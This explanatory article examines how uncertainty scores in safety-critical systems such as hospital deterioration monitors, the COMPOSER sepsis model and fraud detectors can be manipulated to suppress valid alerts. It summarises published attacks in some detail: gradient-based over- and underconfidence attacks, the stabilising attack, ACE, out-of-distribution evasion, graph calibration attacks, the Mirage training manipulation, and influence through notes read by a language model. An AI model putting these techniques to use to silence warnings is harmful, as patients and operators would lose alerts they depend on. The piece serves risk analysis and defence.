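# Whether Uncertainty Scores Can Be Manipulated to Suppress Valid Alerts in Safety-Critical AI Systems

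## How an uncertainty score decides whether a warning is shown

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far to trust each prediction a model makes. In safety-critical systems, the resulting score often determines whether a person hears about a case at all. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two typical uses: a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnostic network that passes control to a doctor when its confidence is low. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces the theory behind such uses to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer.

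An alert is a message prompting a person or another system to act on a possible hazard, and it is valid when the hazard exists. If an uncertainty score controls which alerts reach people, anything that changes the score can suppress a valid alert, even if the model's prediction stays the same. The change may come from an attacker, a dishonest supplier or an ordinary fault. The operator can't tell these causes apart from the screen, because no alert appears in any of the three cases.

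### From the sensor to the screen

A hypothetical hospital monitor predicts whether a patient on a ward is about to deteriorate. Blood-pressure cuffs, pulse probes and laboratory analysers send their readings to the patient's record. Once an hour, a program collects the latest values, fills in any that are missing and passes them to a neural network. The network's last layer outputs two raw numbers, one for "stable" and one for "deteriorating", and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the higher probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence.

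A second program then computes an uncertainty score, meaning any number that should rise when the model's answer is less reliable. A third compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the system changes what it does. Depending on the result, the system may send a message to the nurse's screen, write a line in a log file, or do nothing. As Rabanser writes the basic rule, the system returns the prediction f(x) for case x if the score g(x) is at or below the threshold τ, and otherwise abstains (declines to answer). Some systems then escalate the case to a person, but others do not.

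Chow's analysis relates the confidence threshold to the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of c. If the confidence p is the true probability that an answer is correct, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so it is at least as good as abstaining whenever p is at least 1 − c. A threshold of 0.80 therefore means that an abstention counts as one fifth as bad as a wrong answer. On a ward, a missed deterioration can kill while a wasted visit takes a few minutes, so using one threshold for both kinds of mistake is a compromise even without tampering.

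### What the common scores measure

The cheapest score uses only probabilities that the model has already produced. It subtracts the highest one from one:

u = 1 − max pᵢ

A patient whom the monitor calls stable with probability 0.70 gets a score of 0.30. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for retinal disease screening, includes this score together with entropy, which takes in the whole spread of probabilities:

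H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and with two classes it peaks at ln 2, about 0.69, when both are equally likely. For a two-class monitor, entropy and maximum probability rank cases in the same order of uncertainty, so the choice between them hardly matters. With three classes, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the first set has an entropy of 0.69 and the second has an entropy of 1.04.

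Both of these come from a single run of a single model, which may be confidently wrong for reasons peculiar to its own training. A deep ensemble guards against this by running several separately trained models on the same case. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper substitute that runs one model many times and switches off a random part of it on each pass. Either way, the M predictions scatter around their mean p̄, and their variance serves as the score:

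s² = Σ (pₘ − p̄)² / (M − 1)

The retinal benchmark used 50 dropout passes, and an ensemble of five classifiers on top of one shared image network. Suppose five models in the hospital monitor estimate the probability of deterioration at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The mean is 0.30 and the sample variance is 0.025. If all five estimates were 0.30, the total entropy, calculated from the mean, would still be 0.61 nats, but the variance would be zero. The benchmark also calculates mutual information, which is the ensemble's total entropy minus the average entropy of its members, and reflects how much they disagree. It is about 0.05 nats for the five differing estimates above and zero when all five are 0.30.

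Softmax probabilities have to add up to one whatever the input, so a patient unlike anyone in the training data can still get a confident answer. Researchers call such a case an out-of-distribution input. Distance scores are meant to catch it. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) computes from the model's internal representation of a case instead of its output probabilities:

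d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the representation of the new case, μ is the average representation of the training cases, and C is their covariance, which scales each direction by how much the training cases vary along it.

There are many other methods. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), sorts the ensemble and approximate Bayesian approaches alone into five families. Whichever method is used, the system compares the final score with a threshold.

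### Calibration

A single uncertainty value can't be judged right or wrong the way a prediction can, because there is no ground truth to compare it with, as Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. One can only check whether the values are sensible over many cases, usually by testing calibration. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, gets 80 of them right.

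To measure departures from this, they sort predictions into bins of equal width by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented predictions by the hospital monitor. With two classes, the confidence in the predicted class is never below 0.5, so only five of the ten bins are used.

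| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0.798 | | 0.047 |

This monitor is mildly overconfident, which is the usual direction of miscalibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a modern 110-layer network on the same image task. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, but they don't claim to have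 shown that this is the cause.

Temperature scaling corrects confidence scores by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax step. Engineers fit T on held-out cases. Scaling changes the confidences but keeps the classes in the same order, so the predictions stay the same. This also makes the step a point of attack, because someone who changes T can alter the confidences without affecting accuracy. In a two-class model, for example, a T of 1.8 lowers a confidence of 0.88 to 0.75.

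### Two rules that fail in opposite directions

Systems use scores to decide whether to show a warning in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both compare a similar number with a threshold. An uncertainty alarm alerts a person when the uncertainty score is above a threshold. A confidence filter drops a hazard alert when the model's confidence in it is below a threshold. An attacker can therefore suppress a warning by lowering the uncertainty score in a system that uses an alarm, or by raising it in one that uses a filter.

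In this example, the hospital monitor has an uncertainty alarm that fires when entropy exceeds 0.50 nats. A patient is deteriorating, but the model wrongly calls her stable with probability 0.70. The entropy is 0.61, so the alarm fires and a nurse checks on her despite the model's error. If something raises the probability of "stable" to 0.95, the entropy drops to 0.20 and the alarm stays silent. The prediction is still "stable", so the case counts as one error either way.

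A confidence filter can suppress an alert even when the model's prediction is correct. For example, a model predicts with probability 0.88 that a patient is deteriorating, and the patient is. If the filter's threshold is 0.80, the nurse receives the alert. If the probability falls to 0.75, the model still correctly predicts deterioration, but the filter blocks the alert. An evaluator who compares predictions with outcomes would count this case as a success.

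Ledda and colleagues named two attacks on uncertainty scores. An overconfidence attack searches for a small change to the input that minimises the score, and an underconfidence attack searches for one that maximises it. They treat overconfidence attacks as a violation of the system's integrity and underconfidence attacks as a threat to its availability, reasoning that operators will stop using a system that marks every prediction unreliable. Their experiments cover only overconfidence attacks. This division suits systems that send high-uncertainty cases to a person. It understates the danger of underconfidence attacks when a confidence filter suppresses uncertain alerts, because an attacker can remove one valid alert and leave the rest of the service unchanged, giving operators no reason to stop using it.

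A hospital could run both rules. In the two-class monitor their thresholds coincide, because an entropy of 0.50 nats corresponds to a confidence of 0.80. The alert that the filter dropped at a confidence of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.56 nats, so an uncertainty alarm on the same output would call a nurse. This closes the second gap but brings back many of the interruptions that the filter was meant to remove. The first gap stays open, since a confident "stable" triggers neither rule.

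Accuracy, by definition, cannot reveal either failure. ECE can also fail to reveal them, and may even improve. Suppose the confidence of twenty correct predictions of deterioration in the table falls from 0.88 to 0.75. The bin they enter now holds 120 predictions, 90 of them correct, which matches its average confidence of 0.75, so its gap closes. The gap in the bin they leave widens to about 0.07. Overall ECE falls from 0.047 to 0.044 and accuracy stays at 79.8%, even though twenty valid alerts are no longer shown.

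Alert recall measures this loss. It is the share of real hazards for which an alert reaches the operator at the thresholds in use. If those 1,000 predictions included 50 real deteriorations and 40 of them had produced alerts, losing 20 of those alerts would reduce recall from 80% to 40%.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that withholds predictions

Despite that risk, some systems are built to discard their own warnings because too many false alarms make staff ignore the real ones. Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection in which early treatment saves lives, but models that monitor every patient hourly produce so many false alarms that staff stop trusting them. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that makes a prediction only for patients who resemble those it has learned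 from.

COMPOSER turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory values and the age of each measurement into a compact internal representation, then compares it with two stored sets of cases, one septic and one non-septic. For each set, it adds up the cosine similarities between the new case and the stored ones and reverses the sign, so that an unusual case gets a high score. It then calculates the share of stored cases that are at least as unusual as the new one. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. If the share is above 5% for either set, the case goes to the sepsis predictor.

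In data from more than 515,000 patients, this step withheld about 20% of the hourly predictions for non-septic patients and about 8% of those for septic patients. At the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network on the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, the rates were 0.038 and 0.172. COMPOSER also handles old and missing measurements differently from the plain network, so the filter's share of these reductions (85.5% in intensive care and 77.9% in the emergency department) is unknown.

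On ordinary data, few septic patients had all their septic-period predictions withheld; the median share across the six patient groups was 1.1%. That evaluation did not include deliberate attempts to make a septic patient look unfamiliar. COMPOSER's developers acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. Because the indeterminate label only withholds a prediction, COMPOSER's familiarity test works like a confidence filter, and an attacker could suppress a warning by making the patient look unfamiliar. If the label instead sent a nurse to the bedside, the same score and threshold would serve as an uncertainty alarm, and the attacker would need to make the patient look ordinary.

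*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system used in two San Diego emergency departments, where an alert can be stopped at several points. A cloud service pulls each patient's data once an hour and writes a risk score to the hospital record. A score above the threshold triggers an alert to the nurse, but only when the nurse opens that patient's chart. If the nurse answers "no infection suspected", further alerts on the patient are blocked for eight hours. The other two answers block them for twelve. With these limits, the system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. In-hospital sepsis mortality was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the system. The size of the benefit is uncertain because this was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation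 and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall, but the result is still a reason to take the loss of a valid alert seriously.

A newer version uses a language model to help decide whether to send an alert. Shamim Nemati, one of the developers, had said in a statement from UC San Diego that, as a general principle, no alert goes out if other conditions explain the pattern of risk with higher confidence. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, applied that principle to a defined range of uncertain risk scores. Scores above 0.75 always raise an alert. For scores between 0.50 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, and an alert goes out only if sepsis ranks among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest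 a bacterial infection. False alarms fell from 0.037 to 0.0087 per patient-hour, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%.

The first of those figures is probably too favorable, because for a patient without sepsis, an alert counted as false in the study only if sepsis came first on the list. The live rule fires when sepsis is anywhere in the top five.

There is less evidence from routine use. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, covers August 2024 to March 2025. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts, an improvement on 25–30% under the older version, but the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts over the 20 months before the change and 1,978 over the eight months after it. If those counts are complete, the monthly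 number of alerts nearly doubled, from about 127 to about 247.

### Who can change what

Different people can influence each stage of this path. Someone who can alter a reading affects one patient at a time and needs some idea of how the score will respond. The language model reads notes, so anyone who can write in the record has some influence over alerts in the uncertain band. A supplier can manipulate the score during training, long before the system reaches a ward. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Mirage, which lets a model's owner lower confidence for a chosen group of people while keeping the predicted labels correct.

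Calibration data get less attention than they should. If engineers fit a temperature on a sample with too many of the model's mistakes, the temperature will be higher and confidence will be lower for every patient. COMPOSER's reference sets play a similar role because they define what counts as familiar. The last kind of access requires no knowledge of machine learning. The hospital monitor's administrator can raise the filter threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, which removes the alert at 0.88 even though the data, the model and the score are all sound.

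| What changes | Who can change it | Effect on warnings | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Anyone able to alter a reading, an image or the link that carries it | Moves the score up or down for single cases | Input changes that lower uncertainty, by Ledda and colleagues |
| Surrounding text | Anyone who writes notes or documents that a language model reads | Adds or removes support for an alert when the main score is unclear | Clinical notes in the 2025 version of COMPOSER, by Shashikumar and colleagues |
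| Training | The model's owner or supplier, and whoever provides its training data | Fixes low or high confidence for chosen cases in advance | Mirage, by Rabanser and colleagues |
| Calibration data | Whoever selects the held-out or reference cases | Shifts confidence, or the test of familiarity, for many cases at once | Reference sets in the 2021 version of COMPOSER, by Shashikumar and colleagues |
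| Thresholds and routing | Administrators, system integrators and anyone with their passwords | Leaves every score intact and changes what follows from it | Lockout periods and the open-chart condition, described by Boussina and colleagues |

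## Small changes to an input that move the uncertainty score

An attacker who can alter only the input has to reach the uncertainty score through the model. The usual tool is an adversarial example, an input with small, calculated changes that a person would probably overlook but that shift the model's output. Most research on adversarial examples tries to make the model give a wrong answer. Ledda and colleagues leave the answer out of the goal. Their attack searches for the change δ that solves

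minimise γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the original input, U is the uncertainty score, and ε is the budget, which limits the size of the change. γ is 1 for the overconfidence attack and −1 for the underconfidence attack. For images, the budget usually limits each colour value separately. These values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8.

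An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate the gradient of the uncertainty score, which shows how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. In projected gradient descent, the attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that moves the score as intended, brings any pixel that has changed too much back to the allowed limit, and repeats.

### Pulling every prediction towards the likeliest class

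The obvious way to attack an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout is to minimise the variance of the predictions directly. Ledda and colleagues tried this, but they got better results from a method they call the stabilising attack, which never calculates the variance. It picks the class c with the highest average probability over the sampled predictions, p̄, and minimises

L = −ln p̄(c)

Suppose the five models in the hospital monitor give probabilities from 0.50 to 0.90 that a patient is stable. The attack raises the mean of these probabilities. Since no probability can exceed 1, the mean can get close to 1 only if the lower probabilities also rise close to 1. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean p̄ (dividing by their count) is at most p̄(1 − p̄), so the models' predictions can differ very little when the mean is near 1. The entropy of the average prediction also falls, because that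 prediction moves further from an even split.

The table compares the two methods on invented figures.

| Situation | Five probabilities of "stable" | Mean | Sample variance | Entropy of the mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.61 |
| Variance minimised and nothing else | 0.70 five times | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Stabilising attack | 0.99, 0.985, 0.98, 0.975, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.00006 | 0.10 |

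An uncertainty alarm set at 0.50 nats would still fire in the middle row. In the last row, neither that alarm nor one set on the variance would fire.

An attacker who also wants a wrong answer has to move the average further. It must pass through an even split to get from "stable" at 0.70 to "deteriorating" at 0.98, and at that point entropy peaks and the models may predict different answers. In experiments by Ledda and colleagues, uncertainty rose until the prediction flipped and only then fell.

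In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed using dropout variance to detect adversarial examples, reasoning that inputs built to cause errors would leave a model uncertain. Ledda and colleagues report that the detector caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tested ten detection methods and broke all of them, using an attack objective tailored to each one. Ledda and colleagues report that the attack on the dropout detector succeeded 98% of the time, with notably large changes to the images.

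Ledda and colleagues write that the detector rejected inputs with a variance below its threshold of 0.02, but they almost certainly meant above. In the next lines they describe the attack as bringing the variance below the threshold, and a detector that rejected low variance would have rejected the inputs the attack produced. A detector that rejects high variance fits both the attack and the original reasoning, and it is an uncertainty alarm in the sense used here.

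Part of the effort in Carlini and Wagner's attack went into forcing a wrong answer. An attacker who only wants to keep the alarm silent can skip that step if the model is already wrong about a hazard.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Ledda and colleagues attacked networks trained with dropout, networks that received dropout only after training, and an ensemble of five networks. Each attack took 150 steps, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Neither the stabilising attack nor the direct attack on variance reduced accuracy. Against both kinds of dropout, the stabilising attack lowered entropy and variance more than the alternatives did.

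At 8/255, all the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶, while the variance of trained-in dropout, which had started at a similar level, fell to about 10⁻⁴. Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust method they tested and dropout the most robust. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Carlini and Wagner had also advised that randomisation can increase the change an attack needs. But the hundredfold difference in variance may matter little in use, because an alarm with a threshold of 0.02 would not go off at either value.

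Distance scores were easier to attack. DUQ, for example, stores a central point for each class and measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's internal representation to the nearest centre. Pushing the representation towards a centre lowers the score directly. Even an attack meant to cause a wrong prediction lowers the score without extra effort, so the input does not have to pass through high uncertainty first.

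The same researchers also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 CIFAR-100 images and perturbed the latter. The networks had never seen the CIFAR-100 classes and could not label those images correctly, so a useful uncertainty score should cause them to be rejected first. The scores did this adequately without an attack, but when the attack was allowed to change the images more, the CIFAR-10 images were rejected first.

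Suppose a system always sends the 900 most uncertain of these 1,500 images to a human reviewer. A perfect ranking would send all 900 unfamiliar images. A completely reversed ranking would send the 600 familiar images and 300 unfamiliar ones, leaving the system to handle the other 600 unfamiliar images alone. The reviewer would receive 900 images in both cases, so counting referrals would not expose the attack.

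The test that comes closest to hiding a hazard involves segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel in a picture. The network's uncertainty is usually highest along the edges of objects, and minimising the variance did little to reduce the uncertainty there. Ledda and colleagues instead pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, so that the network would detect no object and produce no uncertain outline. This lowered both entropy and variance across the picture more than pushing the pixels towards a wrong label did. They suggest that a doctor might use such uncertainty maps to decide which tumour outlines need a closer look. The published evidence is two example photographs with a budget of 2/255, which is enough to show that the attack can work but not how often.

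### Ranking errors above correct answers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes ACE, an attack that lowers a model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises it in its wrong ones, whereas an overconfidence attack can treat every case alike. ACE makes a small change to an image and checks whether the predicted class is still the same. If it isn't, ACE halves the change and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. If the class still changes after that, ACE leaves the image alone, so accuracy stays the same by design.

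Both halves could suppress warnings, the first in a system with a confidence filter and the second in one with an uncertainty alarm.

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage by ranking the predictions by confidence, calculating the error rate among those the model would accept at each possible threshold, and averaging those rates. The table gives this average for photographs from ImageNet, a large public image set. The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is slightly more than one colour level out of 255.

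| Model under attack | Accuracy, before and after | Average error, no attack | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, other architectures as stand-ins | 77.6% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, ResNet50s as stand-ins | 77.6% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

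These results are black-box: the attacker could query the target for its predicted labels but knew nothing about its internals. Galil and El-Yaniv calculated the changes on stand-in networks. The attack did more damage when the stand-ins had the same architecture as the target.

In the white-box setting, where the attacker has access to the network itself, a budget of 0.005 raised EfficientNetB0's average error to 55.3%. The maximum for this model is 55.8%, which it would reach if every wrong answer ranked above every correct one in confidence. This maximum is e(1 + ln(1/e)), where e is the share of answers that are wrong. A user who accepted only the most confident fifth of the model's predictions would have received almost only wrong answers.

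Keeping the choice of uncertainty score secret would give little protection, because attacking a different score can do as much damage. Galil and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to reject doubtful inputs. In one version, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when they attacked that output, and to 8.29% when they attacked the ordinary softmax confidence instead. With dropout, attacking the plain softmax score also did more harm at larger budgets than attacking the entropy that the system used.

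Galil and El-Yaniv also found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient than small ones. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and measured how far the variance fell under a much longer search. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because an ensemble could do better than a single network on the first test and worse than dropout on the second.

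ACE requires the true labels, which is an obstacle to a large attack. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model as a guide, or could ignore the true labels and raise confidence in some labels while lowering it in others. The second approach suits alert suppression well, because an attacker could lower the confidence whenever the model predicts a hazard, without knowing which hazards are real.

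### Unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar

Some systems reject inputs that look unlike their training data and pass them to an expert. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked this safeguard by pushing each unfamiliar image towards the known class that the model already rated most likely, much as the stabilising attack did a year later. Their example is a self-driving car that should detect unfamiliar road conditions in extreme weather.

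In the experiments, networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given photographed house numbers. The system rejected any prediction with a confidence below 0.9. DUE and SNGP, two of the methods in the table, combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can estimate the uncertainty of its predictions.

| Method | Letters rejected, before → after | House numbers rejected, before → after |
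|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 80% → 17% | 90% → 2% |
| DUE | 69% → 1% | 95% → 81% |
| DUQ | 98% → 78% | 100% → 72% |
| Ensemble | 44% → 26% | 53% → 43% |
| Ensemble, adversarial training with a smaller budget | 60% → 44% | 93% → 65% |
| Ensemble, adversarial training with a larger budget | 65% → 52% | 98% → 90% |

The attack got nearly every house number past SNGP. DUE failed badly on letters but resisted fairly well on house numbers, so results on one dataset are weak evidence about another. The size of the allowed changes also differed, at 0.1 for letters (about 25 grey levels out of 255) and 0.016 for house numbers (about four colour levels).

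The ensemble rows are not comparable with the others, because Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with a single step and the other methods with ten. A single step can also overshoot. When they raised the budget for house numbers to 0.063, the ordinary ensemble rejected 76% of them, more than before any attack, while DUQ's rejection rate dropped to 4%. A tester who tried only the single-step attack would have concluded that larger changes make an ensemble safer. For the ordinary ensemble at the smallest budget, the paper gives 43% in one table and 39% in another.

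### Calibration attacks on images and graphs

Calibration attacks make a model's confidence a poorer match for its accuracy without changing the predicted labels. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) summarises four that Obadinma and colleagues developed for image classifiers. Two are the overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. A third, like ACE, lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The fourth, a random-confidence attack, gives each image an arbitrary confidence target. It does less damage, but the resulting spread of confidences looks more natural and is harder to notice.

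Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, extended calibration attacks to graph neural networks, which classify an item partly by its connections (for example, a bank account by its payments to and from other accounts). In their hypothetical example of an underconfidence attack, a fraudster deals with both honest and fraudulent accounts until the fraud score drops from 99% to 60%. The model still labels the account fraudulent, but a confidence filter that acts only on high scores would let it go.

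A connection either exists or doesn't, so the attacker cannot nudge it as one would a pixel, and a single change may flip the label. Dang and colleagues estimate the effect of each possible change on both confidence and label, avoid those likely to cause a flip, and keep several altered graphs in play at once. They also replaced the earlier underconfidence objective, which narrows the gap between the two likeliest classes. With three classes, that could stop at probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, where entropy is 0.69 nats, although the maximum is 1.10. Their version minimises the distance from an even spread over all C classes:

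D = Σ pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) = ln C − H

Since ln C is fixed, this is the same as maximising the entropy H.

The attack succeeded on all 100 targets and reduced confidence by 0.364. Random changes to a target's connections also succeeded on all 100 and reduced confidence by 0.237, about two thirds as much. This suggests that ordinary errors in connection data could also push valid alerts below a filter's threshold, though Dang and colleagues did not study such errors.

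Dang and colleagues' overconfidence results show again why expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor way to detect an attack. They tested five calibration methods on four datasets. By my count of the published figures, ECE rose in 13 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in six, in one case from 0.130 to 0.088. A likely explanation is that some of these models were underconfident to begin with, so raising their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. Dang and colleagues nonetheless describe the attack as consistently effective.

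### Does adversarial training protect the score?

The main defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. For each training example, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. Ledda and colleagues (2024) argue that this adversarial training also makes uncertainty harder to manipulate, without a separate defence.

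In a two-class model, entropy peaks at the boundary where the predicted label changes. If no change within the budget can flip the label, an underconfidence attack cannot drive the entropy to its maximum.

Overconfidence attacks move away from that boundary, so resistance to flips is not enough. Here the argument depends on how confident the model becomes during training. Let z be the true probability of a class, α the probability that the model gives it, and β the amount by which an attacker can shift α. Adversarial training then minimises

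−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

and the minimum is at

α = z − β(2z − 1)

Ordinary training would settle at α = z, while adversarial training settles closer to an even split. The entropy therefore starts higher, which gives an attacker more room to lower it.

The proof does not show that the attack will fail. If the attacker can also shift the probability upwards by β, the same formula gives a post-attack confidence of z + 2β(1 − z), which is never lower than z. For the hospital patient whose true probability of being stable is 0.70, with β at 0.20, adversarial training lowers the model's confidence from 0.70 to 0.62, but the attack then raises it to 0.82. Entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.47 nats, below the alarm threshold of 0.50, so the alarm does not sound. The defence's success therefore depends on how much it reduces β, which only experiments can establish. The proof also assumes two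 classes, a very large dataset, and training that reaches a stable balance between attack and defence.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks image classifiers by their resistance to attack. Fifteen were for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They ran both attacks on 8,000 images from each dataset, with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, and calculated the gap between the highest and lowest entropy the attacker could reach. They call this gap the uncertainty span, and a smaller one is better.

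Excluding one model whose result the researchers consider unreliable, the models' average spans ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.348 to 2.272 on ImageNet. With natural logarithms, the largest possible entropy is 2.3 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand. Even the smallest of these spans could move a case across an alarm threshold if its score started nearby. All 23 models had adversarial training, so the ranking includes no undefended model for comparison. Evidence on how undefended networks compare comes largely from the 2023 experiments.

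The models' tendency to be underconfident helped against the overconfidence attack. Afterward, most of the CIFAR-10 models and half of the ImageNet models were still, on average, less confident than their accuracy justified. The other four ImageNet models became overconfident, one by 28 percentage points.

Attacks on unfamiliar images also gave mixed results. Ledda and colleagues used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. For five of the six models they tested on new classes from CIFAR-100, the attack reduced AUROC from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so unfamiliar images tended to get lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones. That model had one of the highest accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images and the widest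 uncertainty span. The model with the narrowest span that the researchers considered reliable ranked only 13th of the 15 CIFAR-10 models in resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. A buyer therefore can't infer that a model has a secure uncertainty score from a high rank in resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

By contrast, Galil and El-Yaniv tried ACE on an adversarially trained model and found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection. The results from Zeng and colleagues lie in between. Their more strongly trained ensemble still rejected 90% of the house numbers under attack, but the rejection rate of the more weakly trained one fell from 93% to 65%. The models, attacks and measures all differ, so we can't tell from these findings how much protection to expect. Adversarial training seems to make the score harder to move on many image models and is a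 reasonable first defence, but a developer would have to test each model's alarm separately.

Adversarial training also has drawbacks that matter for alerts. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the 2024 study classified 64% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet50 that Galil and El-Yaniv used. The underconfidence that helps an uncertainty alarm can also be a problem for a confidence filter. The CIFAR-10 model with the narrowest reliable span was underconfident by 39 percentage points before any attack, so a filter with a threshold chosen for an ordinary model could reject many of its valid alerts even without an attacker. Recalibration would restore the confidence, but it would probably also restore some of the range over which an attacker can move the score. Ledda and colleagues did not test that combination, and they examined only entropy, so the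 effect on variance across an ensemble remains open.

### What the attacker must know and reach

Most of these results assume a white-box attacker. Ledda and colleagues used the target model's gradients in both of their papers, and Zeng and colleagues and Dang and colleagues also used them. A supplier, an insider or anyone who downloads the same public model may have that access, but an outsider attacking a private hospital model usually won't.

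ACE shows that an outsider can still corrupt uncertainty scores, but under favourable conditions. The stand-in networks were trained on the same public dataset as the target, and the attacker could query the target for its predicted labels and had the correct ones. Building good stand-ins could be the hardest part of attacking a model trained on private patient records. However, Carlini and Wagner also broke detectors in a black-box setting, so keeping the model secret would at best delay an attacker.

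The image attacks were also digital. The researchers changed the numbers that entered the network, which in practice would require access to a file, an image archive or the link between a camera and the model. Even with that access, some of the smallest changes might be lost. ACE's budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one colour level, so saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would remove most of the change by rounding. A physical attacker, using something such as a sticker or projected light, would need a change that still works when the angle, distance and lighting vary. None of these experiments tested that, so they are not evidence that someone standing in front of a camera could suppress its alarm.

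The graph attack is easier to imagine outside a laboratory, because a fraudster can alter the data by making real payments. Dang and colleagues sensibly restricted the attacker to connections that touch the target account, but they also allowed the attacker to remove connections, and a fraudster generally can't delete a payment from the record.

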